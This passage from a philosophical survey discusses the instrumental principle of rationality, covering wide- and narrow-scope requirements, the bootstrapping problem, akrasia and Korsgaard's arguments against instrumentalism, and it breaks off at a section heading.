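Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experimental tests of how far changing people's intentions changes what they do. In each test, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36.

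The figures do not show that people often break the instrumental principle, because they compare an intention at one time with behaviour at a later time, and IN(4) concerns what a person intends and believes at a single time. Someone who says in January that she intends to exercise and does not do so in February may have changed her mind, forgotten or lost the opportunity, or she may think that starting in March will do just as well. She would be a counterexample to Finlay only if she kept the intention, knew that she had to act then and still did not act. An average difference between two groups does not show how many people, if any, were in that position.

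Another finding fits Finlay's view fairly well. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran 2006) combined 94 tests of a technique in which people plan when, where and how they will act. The plans improved goal attainment by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If people often fail because they do not notice or remember the right moment, deciding on it beforehand should help them. But such a plan might also help someone who remembers but is afraid, so the result does not show which kind of failure it prevents.

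Researchers could question people at the moment of failure, but the question might remind someone of an intention she had forgotten or prompt her to reconsider it. If a man holding a lit cigarette said that he still intended never to smoke again, Finlay would say that he was reporting a wish. More data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what should count as an intention. The rationalist also does not need to show that knowing failure is common, since one coherent description of it would satisfy the violation condition.

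## Wide-scope requirements and the bootstrapping problem

If Finlay is wrong, and a person can knowingly neglect the means to an end she still intends, we need to say what she has done wrong. The obvious answer is that her intention gave her a reason to take the means and she ignored it. This answer faces a problem that philosophers now call bootstrapping, which the philosopher Michael Bratman discussed in 1981. If the answer were right, merely adopting an end would create a reason or duty to take the means to it.

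The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If intending an end gave people a reason to intend the means, he would have a reason to intend the killing, and he would have created it just by making up his mind. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) describes someone who has no reason to drink a glass of petrol, but who would acquire one by resolving to fill his stomach with whatever liquid is at hand. The same problem affects belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. These beliefs surely do not give him a good reason to believe that he can fly. John Broome points out that if beliefs supported whatever they entail, every belief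 would support itself, since every proposition entails itself.

Korsgaard's demand for authoritative ends is one way to avoid bootstrapping. If an end supports the means only when there is a reason to have that end, the ruler's ambition gives him no reason to kill anyone. Raz takes a similar view. But the would-be murderer who dithered until his victim had left the country remains a problem for this view. Rippon calls people like him "obtuse" and people who pursue bad ends efficiently "clever", and he thinks the obtuse are irrational in a way that the clever are not. Korsgaard's demand does not explain this difference, because on her view neither kind of person has a reason to take the means.

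### Where the "ought" goes

Many philosophers think the explanation depends on how much of the instrumental principle "ought" governs. Let E stand for "she intends the end", B for "she believes that she will achieve it only if she intends the means", and M for "she intends the means". O(…) means that she ought to make what is in the brackets true.

- **Narrow scope:** (E ∧ B) → O(M). If she intends the end and believes the means necessary, she ought to intend the means.
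- **Wide scope:** O((E ∧ B) → M). She ought to make it the case that, if she intends the end and believes the means necessary, she intends the means.

E and B are both true of the ruler, so the narrow-scope formula implies that he ought to intend to kill his rival. The wide-scope formula does not imply this, because the "if" is inside the brackets. Rippon compares it with the claim that, necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. Even if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the mat could have been empty.

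The conditional in the wide-scope formula is false only when E and B are true and M is false. So the formula is equivalent to O(¬(E ∧ B ∧ ¬M)), which means that the agent ought not to combine intending the end, believing the means necessary and failing to intend the means. E, B and M can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and the formula rules out only this one. The ruler can avoid it by intending the murder, by giving up his ambition or by ceasing to believe that he has to kill to achieve it.

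B concerns the need to intend the means, not only the need for the means to occur. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that she cannot pull it without causing pain. She is not irrational if she does not intend the pain, because she can expect to pull the tooth anyway. But she cannot expect to pull it unless she intends to use her instruments.

In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way objects to saving the narrow-scope formula by weakening it so that an intention gives the ruler only some reason to take the means. The weaker formula would not explain what is wrong with someone who does not take them, because people constantly fail to do things they have some reason to do, and usually there is nothing wrong with that. But if someone intends to ride the roller coaster, believes that she must stand in line to do so and does not intend to stand in line, something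 has definitely gone wrong. Way calls this feature of the principle its strictness. The wide-scope formula is strict, but it does not imply that she ought to stand in line, since perhaps she ought not to be at the fair.

Thomas Hill and Stephen Darwall defended versions of the wide-scope view in the 1970s and 1980s, and Broome developed it in a 1999 article. Darwall used it against a popular argument for the Humean view of reasons. In an example adapted from his, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational. If being irrational always meant ignoring a reason, Jo would have a reason to use the cleaver, and it seems this reason could come only from his end. Darwall replied that Jo is irrational because his attitudes fail to cohere, which implies nothing about his reasons. The wide-scope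 view may therefore help instrumentalists against Korsgaard, but it also undermines one argument for the Humean view.

Broome later replaced "you ought" in the formula with "rationality requires of you", and treated it as an open question whether people always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

### How this answers Korsgaard

The wide-scope requirement satisfies the violation condition as long as E, B and ¬M can all be true of someone at once. Finlay denies that they can, but most participants in the debate think they can. Howard is an example if he intends to live past fifty, believes that he needs the injections and does not intend to have them. His intention and his horror of needles are separate states of mind, so we do not have to identify his end with whichever of them determines what he does.

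His end does not need any authority either. Korsgaard thought a requirement on means could have force only if it got that force from the end. According to Rippon, the wide-scope requirement instead applies directly to the combination of attitudes, whether the end is survival, murder or a ride at the fair. He concludes that people could conceivably have reasons of this kind and no others, in which case rationality would be purely instrumental. He does not claim to have shown that we actually have such reasons.

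On this view, Howard could stop being irrational by giving up his plan to live past fifty. Many of us would think this made matters worse. An instrumentalist has to say that we would then be criticising Howard's choice of ends, and that reason does not support the criticism. Korsgaard charged instrumentalism with inconsistency, but this position is at least consistent.

The wide-scope requirement does not answer Hampton's charge, since it too applies to everyone, whatever they want.

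### A ruler who cannot change his mind

Setiya, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, argues that bootstrapping returns when people cannot alter their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* presents the argument using a ruler who can give up neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief about what it takes. In symbols, it runs as follows:

1. O(¬E ∨ ¬B ∨ M). The ruler ought to lack the intention to stay in power, or lack the belief that he must intend to kill his rival, or intend to kill him. (This is the wide-scope requirement in another form.)
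2. He cannot make ¬E true, because he is unable to give up the intention.
3. He cannot make ¬B true, because he is unable to give up the belief.
4. So he can comply with line 1 only by making M true. Intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to complying.
5. If someone ought to do something, and a certain means is necessary for doing it, she ought to take that means.
6. So O(M). The ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

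This is the conclusion that the wide-scope formula was supposed to avoid. Way thinks intentions that nobody could give up are possible, though they may seem far-fetched. A smoker might be psychologically incapable of abandoning his intention to smoke. Or someone else might have the technology to keep the intention in place, and be ready to use it if the smoker begins to waver.

Line 5 is the natural place to object. In a well-known example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can do only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. If so, it seems he ought not to take a necessary means to what he ought to do. However, the example works only because accepting is not enough to get the review written. Way, discussing a similar case of Broome's, notes that we can restrict the principle to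 means that are both necessary and sufficient. The ruler's intention to kill is both necessary and sufficient for complying with line 1, so the restricted principle still leads to line 6.

Bratman instead questions whether line 1 applies to the ruler. He thinks our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and that the ruler cannot govern himself in a matter where he cannot change his mind. Brunero replies that the ruler may not know this. He might reflect carefully and then decide to take the means, which looks like self-government. On Bratman's view, he would then have a reason to be coherent, and so a reason to intend the murder.

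Way's own answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of reasons for attitudes. In a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka, someone can win a million dollars by intending to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize is a state-given reason for the intention, because it comes from the benefits of having the intention. The illness the toxin would cause is an object-given reason against the intention, because it concerns the drinking itself. Way thinks that only object-given reasons affect whether an attitude is rational, so someone who cannot bring herself to form the intention for the money is unlucky but not irrational.

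He then argues that a principle like line 5 does not hold for object-given reasons. In his example, Harry has good reason to give money to charity, but he cannot intend to give it unless he also intends to tell his colleagues. Intending to tell them is therefore a necessary means to intending to give. Yet Harry may have no reason to tell them, since it would only irritate them and he could give the money without doing so. His reason to give is an object-given reason to intend to give, but it does not become an object-given reason to intend to tell them. If the reason against being incoherent is also object-given, the ruler's reason to avoid the forbidden combination does not become a reason to intend the murder. This is a good answer if there is a reason against being incoherent, but Way still has to show that there is.

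### Whether a reason for either is a reason for each

Raz thinks the wide-scope view leads to bootstrapping even for people who can change their minds. In his view, we have a reason to do whatever would make us conform to the reasons that apply to us. The ruler can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by intending to kill his rival, so he has a reason to intend it, as well as a reason to abandon his ambition.

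Rippon points out that this argument never uses the premise that the ruler intends to stay in power. If it works, it shows that everyone has a reason to take the means to every possible end. In Way's example, if you can put your green books on the roof only by taking them off the shelf, you would have a reason to intend to take them off the shelf, even if you don't want them on the roof.

To show where the argument goes wrong, Rippon supposes that people have a reason to speak the language of whatever country they are in. Then an Englishman at home has a reason to speak French if he is in France. Raz's reasoning absurdly implies that he also has a reason to speak French now, in England, because that is one way to make the conditional true. Rippon attributes the mistake to the English word "or". When the instructions on a ready meal are to microwave it or bake it, each method is meant to be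 satisfactory. But a logical disjunction is true as long as at least one of its parts is true. A reason to make a disjunction true is a reason to avoid making both parts false, and it need not favour either part by itself.

The same is true of ordinary reasons. Rippon may have a reason to crack a joke at dinner but none to crack a racist one. Raz is willing to accept consequences of this sort, including Broome's example that someone who could relieve her hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing herself has a reason to do each. He explains why this sounds odd just as he and Schroeder explained the reason to kill the old don. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, defenders of the wide-scope view could say the same about the ruler and grant that he has a tiny reason to intend the murder. So Raz's argument does little to weaken their view either way. The argument about unalterable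 ends is more serious, because its conclusion is that the ruler ought to intend the murder, and because he has only one way left to comply.

### Three ways of becoming coherent

Before her appointment on Friday, the woman with the bad tooth could make her attitudes coherent by intending to see the dentist, by giving up on the tooth or by ceasing to believe that she needs a dentist. The wide-scope formula treats all three alike. But if she stops believing that she needs a dentist only because she does not intend to see one, she is deceiving herself. Even giving up on the tooth seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. Schroeder, Kolodny and others have objected on these grounds that the formula is too symmetrical.

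Brunero, Way and Broome have replied that the requirement only prohibits a combination of attitudes. Separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others, and one of these can prohibit dropping a belief for lack of an intention. This seems reasonable. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut has to give up at least one of these beliefs. The consistency requirement does not determine which, so he needs evidence, such as the sign on the door. We do not usually count this as an objection to the requirement.

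Way also has a formula that removes part of the symmetry, B → R(E → M), where R stands for "rationality requires". If you believe that the means are necessary, rationality requires that, if you intend the end, you intend the means. Because the belief is outside the brackets, the requirement stops applying to a woman who talks herself out of the belief, so she has not complied with it. The ruler can still comply by giving up his ambition, so this formula does not immediately bring back the bootstrapping problem.

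The wide-scope requirement still treats giving up the end and intending the means alike. Suppose a man abandons every end as soon as he sees what it will take. He decides to learn Italian, for example, but gives up when he finds that he would have to study verbs. He never violates the requirement, but he is a poor example of instrumental rationality. Rippon replies that people have good reason to pursue certain ends, and that such a reason, combined with the wide-scope requirement, gives them a reason to take the means. On this view, the man who keeps giving up neglects reasons he has.

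An instrumentalist cannot use this reply, because it relies on reasons to have particular ends. Korsgaard would say that the man has no will, only a heap of impulses, and that a requirement on means is therefore not enough. The instrumentalist could add a requirement not to abandon intentions arbitrarily, which some philosophers accept on other grounds. This would not specify which ends to adopt, but it would be a second requirement of practical reason, so the instrumentalist would have to give up the claim that there is only one.

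One may also doubt that we seek coherence when we look for means to our ends. The woman who trusts oil of cloves can satisfy the wide-scope requirement and still lose her tooth, because her mistake is about dentistry. The requirement also does not cover bad choices between means that nobody thinks necessary, such as taking the slow bus instead of the fast one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers want a theory that also covers desires and unnecessary means, and that others, such as Sergio Tenenbaum, build their theories around intentional actions instead of intentions.

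### What reason there is to be coherent

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny raised a more general difficulty. If people ought to be coherent, there must be some reason for them to be, and it is not obvious what that reason is. Way calls this the normativity problem and discusses the answers that Kolodny considers.

Being coherent may help us do other things we ought to do, but the ruler who becomes coherent by resolving on murder has done nothing else he ought to do. At best, a disposition to be coherent may be useful in the long run. This would not show that the ruler ought to be coherent now, because a disposition can be worth having even if we sometimes have no reason to act on it. Kolodny doubts that even the disposition is useful, since people can restore coherence by dropping the attitude they should have kept.

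Perhaps being coherent is part of what it is to have intentions. If this means that nobody with an intention can be incoherent, nobody can violate the requirement to be coherent. If it means only that people with intentions tend to be coherent, it does not give them a reason to be coherent in every case. Kolodny also considers whether coherence is worth having for its own sake, but finds it outlandish to rank "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

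Way thinks the reason is much simpler. The obvious reason the person at the fair should either stand in line or give up the ride is that she can't ride without standing in line. Way suggests that this fact is itself the reason to avoid intending to ride without intending to stand in line, and Rippon gives the same answer. The reason is object-given because it concerns the line and the ride, not the benefits of having coherent intentions. So it is the kind of reason Way needed to answer the argument about unalterable ends.

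The fact is available only when the means really are necessary. Way says that someone who merely believes they are necessary has an apparent reason, something that would be a reason if it were true. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. He has no reason to drink it, but he would have one if it were gin, which explains why his intention is rational. Similarly, a person who wrongly believes that she must stand in line to ride is irrational if she intends to ride but does not intend to stand in line. *Explaining the Instrumental Principle* also limits the requirement to cases in which the means are necessary or the agent believes they are. It argues that independently plausible claims about reasons, rationality and intentions can then explain why failing to intend the means is irrational.

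Way gives another example to support his view, which might otherwise seem only to restate the requirement. A show starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. You cannot get there, so by the violation condition there can be no reason not to see it. It would still be a mistake to intend to see it, simply because you can't. Even if a billionaire offered you a prize for having the intention, it would be a mistake, although a profitable one. Intending to ride while not intending to stand in line seems to be much the same kind of mistake.

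Brunero's more recent work suggests that these mistakes are alike because a person who is incoherent in this way either has a false belief about the means or will fail to do what she intends. This improves the comparison with logic that Hampton's critics made, because even if all her beliefs are true, she will not do what she intends. We can say this without claiming that what she intends is good.

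But we may be glad that the ruler's intention will fail. Way would reply that the ruler can also avoid the mistake by giving up his ambition, which he ought to do anyway. Way also considers a case in which an evil demon will kill you unless you intend some end and do not intend the means. Way's intuition is that you ought to be incoherent in this case, because the state-given reason to save your life outweighs the object-given reason against the combination. Rationality requires you to be coherent, but that may not be what you ought to do, all things considered. On this view, the instrumental principle lacks the unconditional authority Hampton described.

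### Where the debate stands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2023 survey finds deep problems with every position on whether people ought to be coherent. Those who think there is always a reason to be coherent have to say what that reason is without reintroducing the bootstrapping problem. In a 2021 book, Alex Worsnip argued that considerations of coherence are reasons to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate. Critics have disputed this.

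Other philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, think there is no separate requirement of coherence. In their view, whenever someone is incoherent, she has at least one attitude that her reasons do not support. The ruler, for example, should not have intended to stay in power. This view would suit Korsgaard better than the instrumentalist, since it explains instrumental irrationality by reasons that apply to ends and means separately. But a Humean could still say that those reasons come from desires.

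The difficulty for this view is that reasons often leave us free to choose. Suppose you may either go to the supermarket today or not, and you know you can get there only if you get on your bike now. Your reasons allow you to intend to go, and they also allow you not to intend to get on the bike. Yet if you do both, you are incoherent. Kolodny and Lord have suggested that forming the intention to go can change your reasons, so that you then ought to get on the bike. This brings back a little bootstrapping, but only for ends that were already permissible. Kiesewetter appeals instead to the waste of keeping an intention that you will not carry out.

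Kolodny proposed in a 2005 article that requirements of coherence only seem to have authority over us. When we tell someone that she is being irrational, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do. This feels like a demand to her because she believes she has those reasons, but she may be mistaken. On this account, the ruler may have no reason to intend the murder, even if he feels that he must.

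The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Kolodny's account does not seem to explain. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the intention. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to kill him. She is acting against her own judgement, but she still seems to have satisfied some requirement that she would have violated if she had continued to intend his death without intending to poison the coffee. Kolodny's account works best for people who believe that they have good reason to pursue their ends, and this woman believes that she does not.

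## Whether having an end involves judging it good

The woman who intends to poison the office coffee condemns her own end. Korsgaard's argument depends on the premise that people take themselves to have a reason to pursue whatever they make their end, and cases like hers threaten that premise. If people can have ends without thinking they have a reason to pursue them, they can also fail to pursue those ends, and a requirement to take the means to one's ends would not depend on the ends having any authority.

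### Choosing as accepting a principle

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) describes a reflective person as stepping back from her desires to ask whether they give her reasons to act. Critics have objected that this puts desires outside practical reason, so that they could have no bearing on what she should do. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, replies that even if desires originate outside reason, reason can give them a role in deliberation. Similarly, Korsgaard says in *How We Can Be Free* (2024) that a desire to be healthy may prompt someone to think about exercising, but gives her a reason to exercise only if she wills to be healthy.

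On Korsgaard's account, someone who makes a choice accepts a "law", a general principle about which features of her situation give her a reason to act. In an example of Wallace's, a man decides that being in the mood for an action film is a reason to see John Woo's latest. This commits him to a general principle, perhaps that people choosing an evening's entertainment have some reason to see the kind of film they are in the mood for. He may be wrong about this. Broome reads Korsgaard as claiming that an intention actually gives a person a reason to do what she intends, but Wallace thinks Korsgaard's argument starts only from how things seem to the person choosing.

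One of Korsgaard's arguments concerns the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her. If a desire simply produced a movement of the person's body, it would be hard to say that she had done anything. Korsgaard thinks the action is the person's own because the person claims that her reasons for it would hold on any occasion of the same type. A choice must also be something the person could fail to carry out, and her principle determines what would count as failing.

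Korsgaard also considers a "heroic existentialist", who commits himself to an end without first believing that there is anything good about it. She is not sure such a person is possible. If he is, she thinks he must at least regard his own choice as giving him a reason. Otherwise he would have nothing to say to himself when tempted to stop.

### Burning a roommate's books

Wallace illustrates choosing without endorsing with a man in a spiteful mood who resolves to burn all his roommate's books. The man does not think this is the best thing to do, and may not think it good in any way. But the resolution is clearly his, and he could fail to carry it out, for instance by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen.

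The cookbook example answers Korsgaard's first argument. A person can fall short of a choice only if the choice has some general content, but a plan of action is general enough. The plan "I shall burn all his books, to upset him" determines which books the man still has to burn, even if he does not think that anyone has a reason to burn books.

Korsgaard tries to make room for akrasia by saying that we can "make an exception of the moment or the case". Wallace asks what making an exception amounts to. If the man decides that giving in to spite is permissible just this once, he is no longer acting against his judgement. If he knowingly violates a principle he still accepts, then his choice cannot consist in accepting that principle.

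She could make the weaker claim that he must see some good in what he does, though not enough to justify it. Wallace thinks this is true of most akratic people but not all. On the first warm day of term, a teacher may feel that it would be lovely to go to the beach, and go, without accepting that the pleasure is any reason to miss his class. Angry people sometimes do things precisely because those things are bad. And even an akratic person who sees some good in what he does judges against it overall, so his choice must involve more than his judgements about what is good.

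One might reply that the person judges one thing best but commits himself to another, which he judges good only in some respect. This reply concedes Wallace's point that committing yourself to something is different from judging that you ought to do it. Wallace accepts that whatever people choose must at least appear attractive to them. But an appearance that the person rejects can hardly give the end authority for him. If Korsgaard weakens her premise this far, it can be true of every choice, but it no longer supports her argument.

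In reply to her other argument, Wallace says that the man can tell himself, as he carries the books into the yard, that he has resolved to burn them. This does not justify what he is doing, but he may not need a justification to carry on. People flip through television channels long after they have seen that nothing is worth watching. Someone who has decided to buy a bottle of rum, against his better judgement, may keep looking when the first shop is closed and the second has run out.

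Wallace's examples work best for intentions that people carry out soon after forming them. He grants that it would be peculiar for someone to say that he intends to watch a game next Saturday while believing that he ought to spend the day on admissions files. Such a person would hope not to act on the intention, so he could hardly plan around it. Wallace also concedes that the book-burner would almost certainly stop if he became interested in a football match on television, because by then his anger would have faded.

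### Where choice differs from belief

The premise that people must regard their ends as good gets some of its appeal from an analogy with belief. Sincerely saying "it is true, but I don't believe it" sounds paradoxical. Korsgaard thinks willing is similar, with goodness related to willing roughly as truth is related to belief.

A person who judges that an action would be wrong can still decide to do it. Wallace points out that "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead" does not sound paradoxical. Belief is different, though it does not always follow the evidence. Because evidence can mislead, parents may cling to the belief that their daughter is alive while admitting that everything suggests she went down with the ship. But if they judged it true that she had drowned, they could not also consciously believe that she was alive.

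T. M. Scanlon has suggested that belief can be akratic too. He describes someone who knows that Jones is an artful deceiver but is so charmed in his company that they find themselves thinking he is reliable. Wallace replies that this is only a thought prompted by Jones's warmth, and that it would become a belief only if it displaced the judgement that Jones is a fraud. This seems right about Jones, though Korsgaard could use the same distinction to say that the book-burner's conviction that he ought to stop is only a passing thought. But she would have to say this about everyone who claims to act against their own judgement, and we have no reason to doubt that the woman with the coffee holds the judgement she claims to hold.

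### Cleverness

People who act against their own judgement often do so skilfully, which Wallace calls "cleverness". For example, a man who thinks he should not be drinking might track down the only shop in town that will sell him rum at midnight. If he had set out to buy a bottle and known that only that shop was open, but not intended to go there, he would have been irrational in the way the instrumental principle describes. The principle therefore applies to ends that a person does not endorse.

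It does not apply to whatever he judges best or to whatever he merely wants. The man judges that he should stay sober and fails to take the means to staying sober, but his fault is that he is pursuing the wrong end.

For Wallace, the instrumental principle applies to the ends a person has actively committed himself to bringing about, which need not be the ones he most desires or judges best. So if Howard is committed to living past fifty, he can fail by the standard of that commitment, whether or not he has a good reason to live longer. Wallace therefore does not say that the man looking for rum has a reason to drive to the shop. Like the defenders of the wide-scope requirement, he thinks the man could equally well go home.

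### From intention to consistent belief

Wallace still has to explain why commitment to an end should put anyone under rational pressure to intend the means. He considers Broome's explanation, on which believing something means taking it to be true and intending something means being set to make it true. If you are set to make it true that you get to your eleven o'clock class, and you believe that you will get there only if you set off by half past ten, then logic seems to require you to be set to make it true that you set off by then.

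But logic would then also require Wallace to be set to crush the acorns in the road, and he need not intend to crush them, just as a dentist need not intend the pain she causes. Broome answers that we must be set to make true everything our ends require, but need intend only the means. He then still has to explain what intending involves beyond being set to make something true, which his explanation was supposed to do.

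Wallace prefers to start from a belief that comes with intending something, the belief that it is possible. A person can want global warming to stop immediately without thinking it possible, but nobody can intend something while believing it impossible. For the woman with the bad tooth, his argument runs as follows.

1. She intends to keep her tooth, so she believes that it is possible for her to keep it.
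2. She believes that she can keep it only if she sees a dentist, and that she will see one only if she intends to.
3. So she is committed to believing that she can keep the tooth only if she intends to see a dentist.
4. She does not intend to see a dentist and, if she is minimally aware of her own mind, she believes that she does not.
5. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent. By her own lights, she can keep the tooth, she can keep it only if she intends to see a dentist, and she does not intend to.
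6. Rationality requires consistent beliefs. Unless she changes her mind about what saving the tooth takes, she must either stop intending to keep it or form the intention to see a dentist.

No step mentions whether keeping the tooth is good. The argument would work equally well for the rum or the coffee.

On Wednesday, her beliefs need not conflict. She may think that although she does not yet intend to see a dentist, she still could, so the tooth may survive. Her beliefs conflict when she has run out of time or regards not going as settled. This is only a small problem for Wallace's account, since waiting does not violate the instrumental principle either.

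Because the argument is about belief, it also covers means that are not strictly necessary. Wallace could get to his class without leaving by half past ten if a helicopter picked him up at ten to eleven. He has no reason to expect one, so for practical purposes he has to drive. He could also steal his neighbour's car, but he does not consider that an option, because it would be wrong.

### Mistakes about one's own intentions

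Bratman raised a difficulty for arguments of this kind in 1981. People can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the woman believes that she intends to see the dentist but does not. Her beliefs are consistent, but she has not satisfied the instrumental principle. If instead she intends to go but believes that she doesn't intend to, she satisfies the principle although her beliefs are inconsistent. So the requirement to intend the means seems to differ from the requirement to have consistent beliefs.

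Wallace replies that people can normally tell what they intend just by reflecting, so it is irrational for them to get it wrong. If the woman can rationally believe that she intends to see a dentist only when she really does intend to, then consistency can require the intention as well as the belief. He doubts that there are unconscious intentions, but thinks the instrumental principle would not apply to them if there were. Someone with an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight would not be irrational for doing nothing to carry it out.

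This narrows the gap, but it may misidentify the fault. When a traveller wrongly believes she has packed her passport, consistency does not require her to pack it. She should correct her belief, and she should pack the passport because she needs it for the journey. Similarly, the woman who wrongly believes she intends to see a dentist has made a mistake about herself, but her tooth is in danger because she has not decided to go. Even if she had excellent evidence for her mistaken belief, we would still think something was missing from her plans.

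Setiya's *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007) takes Wallace's approach further, relying on the stronger idea that a person who intends to do something believes that she will do it. The woman then believes that she will keep her tooth, and that she will keep it only if she intends to see a dentist, so she ought to believe that she intends to see one. On this view, the requirement is fundamentally a requirement on belief. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* calls both Setiya and Wallace "cognitivists" and rejects their attempt to reduce the requirement to theoretical rationality.

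The stronger premise removes any doubt about what "possible" means, but it is easier to deny. In a well-known example from Bratman, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to ride on without thinking. He may have no idea whether he will stop, but he still seems to intend to, and it seems he would be irrational if he did not intend to take the turning for the shop. Setiya's argument ends with a belief about what the woman intends, so he too has to explain why she must have the intention itself.

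If Setiya is right, the one norm instrumentalists accept would not be a distinct norm of practical reason. Hampton's question would also arise for the norm of consistency in belief, since that norm applies to people whether or not they want to follow it.

### Plans and self-government

Bratman's own account, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from the purpose of intentions. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. So they settle some matters in advance and leave the details until they need them. A woman who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday can turn down a lunch invitation and ask her sister to collect the children. She also has to work out details such as how to get there. If she never worked out the steps she thought necessary, her plans would not serve their purpose.

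This seems to put the fault in the right place. The woman who only thinks she intends to go has an incomplete plan, even if her beliefs are consistent. Her plan is incomplete whether or not she thinks saving the tooth is good, and a plan to burn books would also be incomplete without matches.

The usefulness of planning does not by itself explain why she should fill in this particular plan, especially if it is a bad one. Bratman also argues that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, an idea that underlies his reply about the ruler who cannot change his mind. To govern herself, a person has to take a stand about what to do. If she intends to keep the tooth but refuses the only means she believes would save it, it is unclear where she stands.

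Korsgaard could welcome this account, because it makes the force of the instrumental principle depend on the value of self-government. If a person has reason to govern herself whatever she wants, self-government seems to be an end that comes from reason. If she has reason to do so only because she cares about it, a Humean can accept the account, but someone who did not care about it would have no such reason to take the means to any of her ends.

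An intention also seems to make a difference that judgements about what is good cannot explain, as with the optional trip to the supermarket. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that accounts which derive reasons for the means only from reasons for the end go wrong when several options are permissible. Letting the intention itself provide the reason leads to bootstrapping. White also rejects the suggestion that intentions matter in such reasoning because of what they predict. Korsgaard says that we have no reason to take the means unless we have a reason to will the end. To explain why someone who has decided on the trip should get on her bike, Korsgaard has to give the choice itself some weight.

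### What a Humean can borrow

Humeans who think that every action comes from a belief and a desire cannot adopt Wallace's account unchanged, because he argues that we can explain instrumental rationality only if we suppose that people have a further capacity to choose independently of their desires. He thinks the point of this capacity is to let us act on our judgements about our reasons, and that our ability to choose against those judgements is a "hazardous by-product".

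But a Humean about reasons need not accept that theory of motivation. She can hold that reasons depend on a person's contingent attitudes and count intentions among those attitudes. Bratman's planning intentions are ordinary states of mind. We can identify them by how they guide conduct and further thinking, without mentioning any judgement about value. Fehige observes that the merit of instrumentalism depends on what we mean by a person's ends. An instrumentalist who identifies ends with intentions can answer the charge about failure, but not Hampton's charge about authority.

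Wallace's argument may also give him less than he hoped for, because it covers only means that a person believes necessary. Someone writing a paper for a summer conference doesn't have to start tomorrow, but starting tomorrow might be sensible given everything else she wants to do. Wallace suspects that criticizing her for failing to take a merely sensible step does presuppose ends that she endorses. If Wallace is right, Korsgaard's premise is false of the simplest cases of instrumental reasoning but may be true of much of the rest.

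Korsgaard can make a similar point about the man who gave up Italian because of the verbs, and who drops every end once it becomes hard. His beliefs are always consistent too. In *How We Can Be Free*, she allows that a person may reasonably give up an end when the means are repugnant. She says that what we will is an action done for the sake of an end, such as exercising in order to be healthy, and that we may decide the end is not worth what it takes. The man who drops every end makes no such decision. To distinguish him from someone who has sensibly reconsidered, we seem to have to ask whether he saw a reason to stop.

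Bratman can reply that plans are useful only if they are fairly stable, so people should not reopen them whenever they feel tired. We can then criticize the man looking for rum whether or not his ends are good. But Korsgaard can ask what keeps a plan stable when he no longer feels like carrying it out. Wallace's book-burner, who gives up when the football comes on, suggests that a bare resolution is often not enough, and Wallace says that choices people do not endorse are the exception. So Korsgaard may be right that nobody could pursue long and difficult projects without thinking most of them worthwhile. This would make endorsement important to a settled life, and it is close to her view that agents make themselves by holding to their ends. But her argument against instrumentalism needs the claim that the man must endorse his end before he can fail to pursue it, and the point about long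 projects would not show that.

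## Deriving ends from the nature of agency

Korsgaard also argues for required ends from what it is to act, rather than from what people think of their ends. This kind of argument belongs to constitutivism, the view that norms of action follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. If acting at all committed a person to some end, she would be committed to it whether or not she wanted it, and instrumentalism would be false.

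Korsgaard's comparison with English grammar, which she used to explain how someone can will an end defectively, also shows how ends might be derived from the nature of agency. In *The Myth of Egoism*, she describes the rules of grammar as procedures people follow in building sentences insofar as they are speaking English. The same rules tell a speaker how to build her next sentence. So they both describe and govern the activity, and someone trying to speak English can't sensibly ask why they apply to her. Korsgaard thinks logic is related to thinking in this way, and that the principles of practical reason are related to willing in the same way.

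This leaves open what the principles of practical reason are. Korsgaard therefore distinguishes a weaker view, on which the principles describe what we do when we will something, from a stronger one, on which we can also work out their content from the idea of self-determination. She thinks egoism plainly can't be derived this way, because nobody would say that a person must will the maximum satisfaction of her desires to count as willing anything. We can also ask whether a person must will any other end a constitutivist proposes to count as willing anything.

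Someone who dislikes English grammar can speak French instead, but Korsgaard thinks that human beings have no alternative to acting. (David Enoch doubts that this settles the matter, since someone might be content to be a "shmagent", who is like an agent but lacks the aim said to constitute agency.)

### From acting to universal laws

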